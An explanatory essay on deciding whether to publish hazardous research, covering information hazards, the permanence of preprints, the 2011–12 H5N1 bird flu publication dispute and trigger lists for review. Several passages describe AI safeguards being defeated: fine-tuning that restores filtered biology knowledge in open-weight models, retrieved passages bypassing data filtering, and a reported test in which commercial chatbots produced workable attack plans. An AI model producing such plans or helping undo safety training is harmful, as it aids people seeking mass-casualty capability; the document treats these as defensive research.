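# Deciding whether to publish hazardous research findings and methods

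## What a hazardous disclosure is and why it cannot be undone

Some true research findings can help a reader do serious harm. Virologists, security researchers and AI developers all occasionally come across such findings, and they face much the same decision about whether to publish now or wait. A researcher who waits can still publish later, but once she publishes, neither she nor her employer nor her government can make the information secret again.

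The danger is usually called an information hazard. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines this as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The definition excludes false information, though that can also hurt people. This restriction matters for any attempt at repair because a working method, unlike a false claim, cannot be refuted and remains usable.

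The definition is wide enough to include film spoilers. Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on regardless, because ignorance is often more dangerous. So calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it. Governments worry about a narrower class called dual-use research of concern, which is research whose results somebody can reasonably be expected to misapply directly to cause serious harm. The Meselson Center, which works on biological risks at the US research organisation RAND, uses a similar threshold in its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). Its concern is information that somebody could misuse with little or no modification, and with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

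Bostrom classified information hazards both by the harm they do and by the way the information travels. Three of his six categories for how it travels cover most of what can go wrong with a research paper: data hazards, idea hazards and attention hazards. (The others concern bad examples, social signals and vivid presentation.) A school exam can illustrate the first three. A leaked answer key is a data hazard, because its specific content does the damage by itself. The remark that the teacher reuses old questions is an idea hazard, because a pupil who hears it can work out the rest. A notice asking pupils to leave alone the old papers on the library's open shelf is an attention hazard, because it points them to papers that few had a reason to look at before.

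Attention hazards are easy to miss because they can arise from information that is already in the literature. Bostrom argued that someone who wants to do harm faces a vast search among possible means, and that experts who worry aloud about one of them shorten the search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that the renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols inspired a Japanese programme by suggesting to Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful. It also reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. According to the RAND researchers, al-Qaeda's deputy leader began that programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and journals, and worked from methods in published articles. Lewis's account, which attributes the harm to attention, and RAND's, which attributes it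 to published methods, may both be right. The group put together a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out the attack it had in mind, so neither account shows that reading was enough.

### What a publication can give away

Suppose an AI laboratory finds that a small, cheap model can do some dangerous task as well as a large one. Its staff could disclose four separate things. The first is an existence proof, which is the bare fact that a small model is enough. Other laboratories would then know that such a model is worth searching for, but not where to look. The second is the result, meaning the measurements, the conditions and the size of the effect. The third is the method, which here would be a training recipe (the data, algorithms, settings and order of steps that produce the model) or an elicitation method (prompting, tooling or further training that brings out more of what an existing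 model can do). The fourth is the finished model, which they could put online for anyone to download.

These disclosures leave the reader with very different amounts of work. The enabling detail is the part of a finding that lets a reader reproduce the dangerous result. In AI this is usually in the method, but in biology it can be in the result itself, because a genetic sequence is both a discovery and something close to an instruction. A finished model can be used without reproducing anything. A written method is sometimes not enough, since laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that a text doesn't contain, and Lewis and colleagues think this may be an important barrier to misuse. An existence proof helps more than it may seem to, because a suitably equipped developer who knows that something can work, as in Bostrom's example of the atomic bomb, can start looking for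 the details.

A hazardous finding or method can get out well before a journal publishes it. First disclosure is the first time it leaves the group that controls it, whether through a conference talk, a preprint, a code repository or a conversation over dinner. It starts to become permanent at that moment, regardless of when the journal publishes the article.

### How a finding becomes permanent

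The first reason a disclosure cannot be undone is that copies remain. Many authors post their papers on preprint servers, which are public archives for manuscripts that haven't yet been peer reviewed. The people who run these archives intend to keep what they receive. On arXiv, a large server used heavily in physics, mathematics and computer science, authors can withdraw a paper until the server announces it. After that they can only add new versions, and the earlier ones stay public, according to arXiv's instructions in *To replace an article*. bioRxiv has a similar rule for biology and medicine, and removes papers only in extraordinary circumstances, according to its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023).

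This makes late redaction (republishing a finding without its enabling details) nearly useless. If someone posts the full text on Monday and a redacted version on Thursday, both are public, and a reader can compare them to see exactly which lines the author thought dangerous. Withdrawal is no better, because withdrawn papers can still be found. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected over 14,000 from arXiv, with the authors' comments on why they withdrew them, as a dataset for research on retraction, and supplied scripts for extracting the full text of a subset. Even if a server deleted a paper, copies would remain on readers' machines, in their email and on other sites.

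After a hazardous finding is published, a specialist may need only one reading to remember the idea that made a method work. Other people cite the finding, repeat it with variations and sometimes explain it more clearly than the original authors did, so it soon appears in several other works. By then, removing the original paper would change little.

AI models are a newer route by which retracted findings can keep spreading. Developers train language models on very large collections of text, including scientific papers, and many chatbots also search the web while they answer. Several researchers have tested how these systems handle retracted papers. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (Thelwall et al., 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise problematic papers 30 times each. None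 of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a serious concern. The team didn't ask the model directly whether a paper had been retracted because, as Thelwall explained in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, an ordinary user wouldn't ask either.

Other tests had similar results. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* covers a test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 publications. The chatbots were unreliable at identifying retracted papers and gave different results for the same prompt.

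The GPT-4o models are old by now, and a current system that looks up a paper's status may do better. That would hardly help with a hazardous finding. These tests concern papers that were wrong or suspect, which do harm when readers aren't warned about them, but a warning doesn't make a dangerous method that works any less useful to a malicious reader.

Retraction fails for the same reason. bioRxiv describes withdrawal as a way to alert the community to flaws, so that nobody uses or cites the work inappropriately. That corrects the scientific record, but readers still know what they read, and the process is poorly suited to a paper that is dangerous because it is correct. An author who retracts a finding because it is dangerous in effect confirms that it works. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*,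 a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues have a similar worry about late attempts at secrecy, because a public dispute over whether a paper should have appeared advertises the paper, and bad actors can learn from it which approaches experts consider most dangerous.

### Taking the knowledge out of a model

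Nobody can erase what a reader remembers, but developers can choose the text they train a model on. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests how much that choice can achieve in open-weight models, whose numerical parameters (the weights) anyone can download, alter and run. The paper opens by quoting the International AI Safety Report's point that once a model's weights are public, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies.

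The team built a two-stage filter to remove hazardous biology from the training data. A keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms, and the rest passed without further review. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

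To measure what the models had learned, the team used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is closely related to dangerous work but not dangerous itself. One sample question concerns the kind of H5N1 bird flu experiment that scientists and governments argued about publishing in 2011 and 2012, an example of where disputed research can end up. A model could score 46 percent on the test by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. So the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

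On that harder version, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance, and the team saw no loss on unrelated subjects. For a released model, resistance to tampering matters more. The filtered models substantially resisted the team's attempts to teach them the missing biology, through up to 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training, tend to fail within several hundred steps. Filtering is a real improvement but not an enormous barrier, because each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined group could try much harder.

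However, the filtered models answered well when the experimenters put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. A model connected to a search engine can fetch such passages while they are public, so filtering the training data does little about a paper that anyone can still find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model gives less extra help in that situation, because a person could run the same search. A safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text did help against supplied passages, but none of the defences they tested withstood supplied passages and further training together.

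The follow-up of October 2026 is less encouraging. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved that the absence of information does not by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it. They measured information in the standard statistical sense, as the degree to which one thing depends on another. In one deliberately simple example, a model with no information about the task recovers the ability in a single training step. They also returned to the Deep Ignorance models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse, depending on how they set up the comparison.

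In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow an attacker down but reject treating removal as proof of safety. The evidence supports this position better than their suggestion elsewhere that filtering may add little or no resistance, since their comparison on these models ran for only 293 training updates, with three repetitions. A researcher deciding whether to publish can't count on every developer to filter out her text before training, and filtering comes too late for models already trained on it.

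### Publishing now or later

Publishing hazardous research is harder to reverse than most public decisions. A parliament can repeal a law, a regulator can rewrite a product rule, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off a feature in an afternoon. The old decision may have done damage, but it no longer applies. Schatz's *Science publishing versus security* quotes John Marburger, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, drawing the contrast at a workshop on publication and security: "We can outlaw biological weapons but not the knowledge to make them."

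A researcher who withholds a finding can still publish it later, but publication cannot be undone, so waiting has a value that a plain weighing of benefit against harm leaves out. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a finding has a 5 percent chance of being seriously hazardous, and that publishing it would do 100 units of net harm if it is and bring 10 units of benefit if it isn't. Publishing today has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units. Suppose also that waiting a month reduces the benefit by 1 unit, and that a review during that month will establish for certain whether the finding is hazardous. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 units, nearly twice as much, because the researcher can withhold the finding if it turns out to be hazardous.

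Reviews miss things, of course, and other people do research too. Let p be the chance that the finding is hazardous, H the net harm if it is, and d the cost of the delay. Let r be the chance that the review catches a real hazard, and q the chance that somebody else publishes the same thing within the month and does the same harm. Waiting beats publishing when

p × r × (1 − q) × H > (1 − p) × d

With r at one half and q at one tenth, the left side of the example comes to 2.25 and the right side to 0.95, so waiting is still better, but by a smaller margin. If nobody uses the month to find anything out, r is zero, the left side is zero, and the delay brings only a loss. The case for waiting depends on what someone does with the time, such as carrying out a review or working on a defence.

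Waiting to publish can also have irreversible effects. If another group publishes first, perhaps without noticing the danger, the first researcher can no longer decide the wording, the timing or the warnings. In Australia in 2001, researchers who wanted to control mouse populations found that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. According to Lewis and colleagues, the government judged publication safer largely because another group might modify a contagious virus in a similar way without considering what it could create. Critics answered that a hint about defeating a smallpox vaccine could only endanger people. Some experts, though, thought the paper had helped the security field by prompting work on drugs that could back up the vaccine. If the researchers had not published, that work might have started later, and the lost time could not have been recovered.

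In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. Believing that no countermeasure existed, they left out the genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement. Lewis and colleagues argue that the omission also severely restricted the number of groups able to develop a countermeasure. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original report and showed that an antitoxin doctors already had neutralised the toxin.

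## The dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

The best-documented decision about hazardous research concerns two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. H5N1 had been devastating flocks since 1997. It rarely infected people, but more than half of the known patients had died, and health officials feared that the virus would one day start spreading from person to person. In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, convened a panel that put experiments on this risk among its priorities, and NIH then paid for several. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalls in *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (*Scientific American*, reprinting a May 2012 *Nature* article) that the panel looked closely at laboratory safety but the possibility of misuse "didn't really surface".

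NIH funded one project led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Fouchier's group altered H5N1 until it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka's group put one H5N1 gene into a milder flu virus, and the hybrid also spread through the air between ferrets, without killing any of them. Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals in this way. The experiments suggested that it could, though they couldn't establish that either virus would spread among people.

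### The talk in Malta and the first recommendation

Fouchier announced his result at an influenza conference in Malta in September 2011, months before any journal published it. He told the audience that his team had "mutated the hell out of H5N1" and that someone had persuaded him to do something "really, really stupid". According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, the speech caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and the United States. The talk was the first disclosure of the existence proof, and Fouchier's wording also made it an attention hazard.

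Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. In *H5N1*, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich (2014) describes how the manuscripts reached the White House's national security staff, who took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board was a committee of outside experts that NIH managed, and it had no legal power over journals. In 2005 it had reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus and recommended full publication, and it had never advised anyone to withhold anything.

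Eight members of the board began receiving the manuscripts by courier on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined them. Over five and a half weeks, the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, was at first very uncomfortable with redaction, which he thought was a slippery slope, but he changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, supported the research but repeatedly pointed out that nobody could take the details back after publication.

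The board gave its advice, which was not binding, on 21 November, and the government made it public on 20 December. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) reports that the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone replicate the experiments. The board also advised the authors to say more about the purpose of the work and its safety measures. NIH added that the government was setting up a system, known as managed access, to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. Redaction depended on this system, which did not exist yet, because the editors of both journals said they would consider redacted papers only if the full details could reach the flu researchers and surveillance laboratories that needed them.

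### A pause in research and a meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) objected within days, warning in a statement of 30 December that the research could undermine the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (reproduced in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012*, 2012). Countries had reached this agreement to share flu virus samples and information about them only that year, after long negotiations. Countries that share samples expect to see what others learn from them. In Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, American talk of redacting information sounded like a plan to keep it from the countries that had the disease.

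On 20 January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible. The moratorium did not affect whether the journals could publish the experiments already finished. Murdock and Koepsell (2014), in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, describe it as a way to give scientists time to talk to the public and governments time to work out a policy. The researchers later extended the moratorium until 2013.

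WHO then brought 22 experts to Geneva for two days in mid-February. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka, a member of the NSABB, and representatives of the US institute that had funded the work, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that their findings would help people watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and develop vaccines. They also explained that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, which many people outside their laboratories had not understood. The group agreed to extend the moratorium and to publish both papers in full later.

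Most participants in the WHO meeting were academic flu researchers, so their consensus is better evidence of what that field wanted than of the security risk. *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, a commentary from Seton Hall University, asked whether people who thought the risks outweighed the benefits would be heard in the process that followed.

### The second vote

NIH asked the board to reconsider, and the board met near Washington on 29 and 30 March. The members spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts. They questioned the authors, heard from flu experts and journal editors, and received a classified briefing from national security officials. They then recommended unanimously that *Nature* publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

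The 12 who voted in favour asked Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would help someone build a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between mammals. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said later that even these members were uneasy, because they were still unsure how dangerous the virus was.

Some of the six also objected to how NIH had run the meeting. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, felt he had too little time to assess new data that had not yet gone through peer review. In a letter that soon leaked, Osterholm complained that NIH had chosen one-sided presentations in favour of publication. He added that Fouchier had told the meeting about further work that would bring the same problem back to the board. NIH replied that it had designed the agenda to give the manuscripts the most rigorous scientific review possible. There was also a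 conflict of interest, since NIH had funded the experiments, managed the board and gave grants to several of its members. One of them, the virologist Michael Imperiale, admitted that the thought of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he voted for publication on his conscience.

The government accepted the advice three weeks later. Francis Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary agreed both papers should appear in full. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, after he obtained a licence from the Dutch government.

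### Where the majority and the minority disagreed

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The board started with a strong presumption in favour of publishing. It would restrict research only if someone could directly misuse it to create a significant and near-term risk, or if the risks were so large that no benefit could justify them. Both sides agreed that the two papers still counted as dual-use research of concern.

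The majority thought the data were not immediately enabling because, in their reading, neither revised manuscript described a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's paper did describe one. His viruses spread by the respiratory route and appeared as pathogenic as the H5N1 strain he had started from, which in nature is very dangerous to people. Kawaoka's data worried the minority less because he had worked with milder strains.

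The disagreement was mostly about how dangerous the virus was. Nobody claimed that it would be especially hard to make, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity noted that both teams had used well-known techniques. The majority relied on Fouchier's clarification that ferrets infected through the air did not die, and that his virus was lethal only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. But the unaltered virus behaved the same way, according to the board's later *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). So the clarification corrected an exaggerated picture of the experiment without showing that the changes had made H5N1 any milder. Relman similarly said he had seen nothing to convince him that the mutants were less virulent than the original virus. On the public evidence, the minority had the better case on this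 point, although neither side could say what the virus would do in people.

The two groups also disagreed about surveillance, the continuous testing of viruses from birds, farm animals and patients. The majority expected that laboratories that knew the mutations could look for them in the field, better judge which strains were threatening, and choose strains for vaccines. But they said only that the data "may" help, and that researchers still had to validate the idea. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently from those selected in the laboratory, so a list of laboratory mutations could distract people from the changes that mattered. They also doubted that the existing surveillance network could catch a highly transmissible virus before it had spread, even if laboratories knew which mutations to look for.

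The two sides had less to argue about on international cooperation. The majority feared that other countries would see the United States as censoring information they needed for public health, and would then share less of their own. The minority agreed that global cooperation was essential, but doubted that the benefits of releasing Fouchier's data would be fully realised soon. They did not think the diplomatic harm, though real, outweighed an immediate danger, while the majority saw no immediate danger and so gave the diplomatic harm great weight.

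### What had changed since December

The board reversed its stance partly because of changes to the manuscripts. The science journalist Ed Yong (2012), in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, reports that the authors had rephrased their papers without adding new data. *Science* had given Fouchier more space to explain the public health benefits, and he now stated plainly that the airborne virus did not kill the ferrets it infected. He said the first version had included this information less explicitly and the board had misunderstood it. The board later described the revisions slightly differently, mentioning new information as well as clarifications. Keim suspected that the board would have voted against publication if the papers had come back in their original form.

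Other reasons for the reversal came from outside the papers. The members heard the classified security briefing and saw unpublished epidemiological findings, which strengthened the case that the mutations were relevant to viruses in the wild. On the first day of the meeting, the government issued a new policy for overseeing such research. Keim said that this affected his view, because his judgement of the two papers had always depended on what experiment would come next. Outsiders could read the policy but could not check the briefing or, at the time, the epidemiology, so they had to take an important part of the evidence for the reversal on trust.

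The viruses and the techniques for making them were the same as in December. Nobody had settled how far results in ferrets apply to people. Nobody had produced a better defence either, and in November 2012 the board still considered the available countermeasures inadequate for a widespread H5N1 emergency.

The board's options had also changed. In November 2011 the members could recommend redaction. By the end of March officials had explained the many obstacles to this, and the members understood that they could vote only for full publication or for none. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access to certain data, so at least some of the 12 were choosing full publication over suppression after losing their first choice. The reversal therefore isn't good evidence that the board had come to think its first advice wrong.

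### Why redaction failed

To redact the papers on terms the journals would accept, the government needed a lawful way to send the missing details to hundreds or thousands of people abroad. No agency had a system for deciding who had a legitimate need, checking them, sending them the material and stopping them from passing it on. John Holdren, who directed the White House's science office, explained in a letter to a congressman that the government had never needed such a system, because the board had never before recommended holding back part of a paper. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) describes the letter.

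Holdren wrote that officials had considered using export controls on sensitive goods and technology, but had found serious legal and procedural obstacles to doing so in time. Collins gave the board a similar account in March. Export rules complicated sending the details abroad, and because of other countries' freedom-of-information laws, the American government could not be sure the details would stay confidential there. Sharing the details selectively could also damage the virus-sharing agreement that the surveillance effort relied on. The board learned that officials were still looking for a mechanism.

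In 2007 the board had recommended that the government develop strategies for communicating sensitive research, including restricted publication. Little came of the recommendation, partly because scientists resisted new procedures. When the H5N1 papers arrived four years later, officials had only a few months to design a vetting system, make it comply with several countries' laws and satisfy two impatient journals. Keim said that the researchers hated the plan, the people who would not receive the data hated it, and the government "couldn't figure out how to do it".

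Redaction also came too late to protect the main result. After Malta, any virologist who followed the news knew that H5N1 could become transmissible through the air between ferrets, and had heard roughly how Fouchier's group did it. Redaction could still have protected the exact mutations and methods, which would have saved a reader with modest skills a lot of work but were probably worth less to a good flu laboratory. Fouchier said on a podcast in March that his team and Kawaoka's had found some of the same mutations, which shocked them both, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). That overlap between two expert groups doesn't show how quickly a less expert group would have found the mutations.

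Secrecy also made the public argument worse. For months the press reported that the airborne virus was as deadly as wild H5N1, and Fouchier did not feel free to correct this while *Science* and the board were reviewing his paper. Yet he told reporters it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses that you can make", and Keim described it to them as worse than anthrax. Ehrlich describes leaks, some inaccurate, and commentary by people who would not have read the manuscripts. The board's members had sworn confidentiality and could not respond. The plan also kept the details from people who might have calmed the discussion.

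### The Dutch export licence

American approval was not enough for Fouchier, who worked in Rotterdam, because the Dutch government held that sending his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, was an export under a 2009 European Union regulation. The regulation requires a licence to export certain goods and technology that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including highly pathogenic avian flu viruses and related technical data. It exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier claimed both exemptions.

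In mid-April 2012, Fouchier said that he would submit the paper to *Science* without an export licence. He reasoned that once the journal had it, the American constitution's protection of free speech would prevent the Dutch government from stopping publication. A ministry spokeswoman pointed out that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. On 19 April the responsible state secretary, Henk Bleker, told the Dutch parliament in a debate that publication was not banned, but that the paper needed an export licence (Tweede Kamer, 2012). Fouchier then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April.

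The Erasmus Medical Center still went to court to challenge the principle that scientists needed a licence to publish. It lost in September 2013. The district court held that the work went beyond basic research because making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal. It added that judges should read the exceptions narrowly, and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

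Fouchier's defence in the Netherlands was hard to reconcile with his defence in America. He had stressed how useful his findings would be for surveillance and vaccines to persuade the board and WHO, but to escape the export rules he had to show that his research was not directed mainly at any practical aim. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed for Arms Control Law, thought the two claims "not so coherent". Scientists who have to justify publishing by its benefits will often face this problem, at least where the law treats useful research more strictly than research done out of curiosity.

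On 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment on procedural grounds. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so in the court's view the medical center had nothing to gain from the case and the lower court should not have heard it. The appeal judges did not decide whether the experiments were basic or applied research, or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. To get a ruling on these questions, a researcher would have to refuse to apply for a licence or contest the refusal of one.

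Both sides could find some support in the annulment. Van der Bruggen suggested that it might have removed the licence requirement along with the judgment that supported it, but he also said that most people believed the old rules still applied. In written answers to parliament in October 2015, published as Ziengs and Schippers's *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid* (2015), the health minister said that the ruling left the export-control system intact. She added that the system did not prohibit publishing, since officials weigh each case before deciding.

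The courts also left open what counts as an export when a document can be sent round the world in minutes. On a strict reading, an author who publishes in a Dutch journal may need no licence, though readers in every country can see the article the same day. It is just as unclear whether a conference talk abroad needs a licence. Fouchier had given his talk in Malta without anyone asking for one. He said in 2013 that the ruling did not cover his plans for H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had caused 43 deaths in China that year, because it was not on the list of controlled viruses.

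### What hindsight shows

There is some evidence that the findings were useful. Lewis and colleagues point out that the mutations had all occurred in natural bird flu strains before, though never together in one strain. Surveillance laboratories therefore had a reason to look for them. A 2017 review, *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research* ("gain-of-function" research gives a virus new abilities), reports that scientists have since found some of the combinations in H5N1 viruses from birds and human patients, and that experiments of this kind have informed surveillance and pandemic planning in parts of Asia and the Middle East. *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments*, from 2014, describes how knowledge of such mutations helps experts choose candidate vaccine viruses, the strains that manufacturers would start from in a pandemic. *Improving pandemic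 influenza risk assessment*, also from 2014, explains how quantitative results from animal experiments can feed into a scoring tool that ranks flu strains by threat.

This supports the majority's expectation that the data would be used, but it doesn't show how much difference they made. Data can "inform" a decision without changing it, and none of these three accounts identifies an outbreak that officials caught earlier, or a vaccine strain they chose differently, because the two papers appeared in full. The board's original plan, had it worked, would also have provided much of the benefit, because the laboratories that test flu viruses would have received the details. The later record is therefore better evidence of the value of sharing the mutations with surveillance laboratories than of sharing them with everyone.

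As far as is publicly known, nobody has used either paper to cause harm. This does not prove that the majority was right, because the minority was worried about a small chance of an enormous disaster, and we should expect a long quiet period whether that chance is small or zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication added a risk of 1 in 1,000 each year that somebody would cause a pandemic killing ten million people. That is an expected 10,000 deaths a year, far more than a modest improvement in surveillance could easily justify. Yet the chance of seeing no such pandemic in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026 would be 0.999 to the power of 14, or about 98.6 percent, compared with 100 percent if publication had added no risk. Fourteen quiet years therefore hardly help us tell the two cases apart.

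Taken alone, 14 years without a disaster rule out only annual risks above about 19 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Nobody on the board had suggested a risk close to that high. The absence of a disaster also has other possible explanations. The Dutch health minister noted in 2015 that a biological attack was unlikely in practice, partly because an effective weapon is technically very difficult to make. If that difficulty has protected us, the protection may weaken as the techniques become easier, while the papers remain available. And a state that learned something from them for a secret weapons programme would have no reason to announce it.

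Likewise, if someone misused one of the papers tomorrow, that alone would not show that the 12 members had judged badly on what they knew in March 2012. It would be fairer to criticise them for relying on the ferrets' survival, or for settling for a choice between two bad options, than for an outcome that no one could have predicted with confidence.

In retrospect, the delay looks better than the plan for redaction. During the roughly nine months between the talk in Malta and the second publication, the researchers corrected a serious misunderstanding about how lethal their viruses were, and the government wrote an oversight policy it had put off for years. Fouchier himself said in April 2012 that the time had been necessary. If officials had started sooner, they would have had more time to work on a system for controlled sharing, which they failed to build. In March the board had urged the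 government to build one quickly, because it expected more findings that should reach some people and not others. In November it said the design of such a system needed considerable further discussion, and in 2014 Ehrlich was still calling for a way to share such results with trusted researchers.

The hazard was visible well before the autumn of 2011. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies had listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved special scrutiny. Keim counted at least two of them in the H5N1 work, since the researchers had set out to change which animals the virus could infect and to make it spread more easily. In a letter to parliament in September 2012, Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), Dutch ministers acknowledged that the Netherlands had no worked-out policy for handling dual-use research at the stages of application, experiment and publication.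 Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, and van der Bruggen says Fouchier used the code when he began the project. The code was meant to make researchers think about misuse, but it did not settle whether to do this experiment or announce its result.

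## Recognising a hazardous finding before it is first shared

By the time a manuscript reaches an editor, its authors have usually told other people what is in it. Fouchier had already described his main result in Malta before anyone could advise him to leave something out. Every early disclosure, even a progress report to a funder, leaves the author with fewer choices later. After a talk, she may still be able to withhold the details others would need to repeat the work, but her audience knows the result is possible. If she has uploaded working code, there may be nothing left to withhold, even if she hasn't started writing the paper.

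The authors are also in a worse position to judge the risk by then. A team that has spent three years on an experiment, and needs the paper to win its next grant, has a strong incentive to think the result harmless. It would have lost much less by choosing a safer experiment at the start.

### Four chances to notice

At the proposal stage, the researchers can still change the experiment, and they have almost nothing to keep secret yet. They may be able to answer the same question with a milder virus or a weaker AI model, and a funder can set conditions on how they communicate the results. But a proposal covers only what the researchers expect to find. The Australian team that modified the mousepox virus was trying to make a contraceptive for rodents, so an honest answer on a proposal form might have raised no alarm.

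The next check should therefore come with the first surprising result. Perhaps three or four people know about it then, and they can agree whom to tell before anyone describes it in a shared notebook or a group chat. They still control who learns the details and who learns that it works. They can also decide whether to run the follow-up experiment, which might turn a chance result into a reliable method.

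An internal presentation exposes the finding to many more people. Forty colleagues may attend, some of them visitors, and the slides may stay on a shared drive for years. The head of the laboratory can limit the audience beforehand, or ask the speaker to give the conclusions without the procedure. After the talk, keeping the finding secret depends on the discretion of everyone who attended.

Authors who haven't posted a preprint can still control the wording, timing and amount of detail when they submit a paper. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, removed hazardous details from a report at about this stage. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, GAO staff covertly tested four commercial chatbots in spring 2026 and obtained attack plans that outside experts judged workable. The published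 report omits the prompts and recipes and does not identify which model produced which plan. Because GAO removed this material before publishing anything, readers had no fuller version to compare with the redacted one. The report still revealed that a user could get round the safeguards of all four models.

### How a trigger list works

A trigger list gives anyone checking a project at these points narrow questions that a busy researcher can answer in a few minutes. These are more useful than asking "Could this be dangerous?", because almost any result in biology could help somebody do harm, and many scientists have never had to think about misuse. If the answers match the list, people with more time and expertise look at the project.

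Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the US policy of March 2012 combined two lists. One named 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the H5N1 virus. The other named seven experimental effects, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to spread. A proposal for federal funding needed further review if it involved an agent from the first list and the researchers could reasonably anticipate an effect from the second. Reviewers then checked whether the project met the full definition of dual-use research of concern. If it did, the funding agency weighed the risks and benefits, reviewed a plan for reducing the risks, and could refuse funding.

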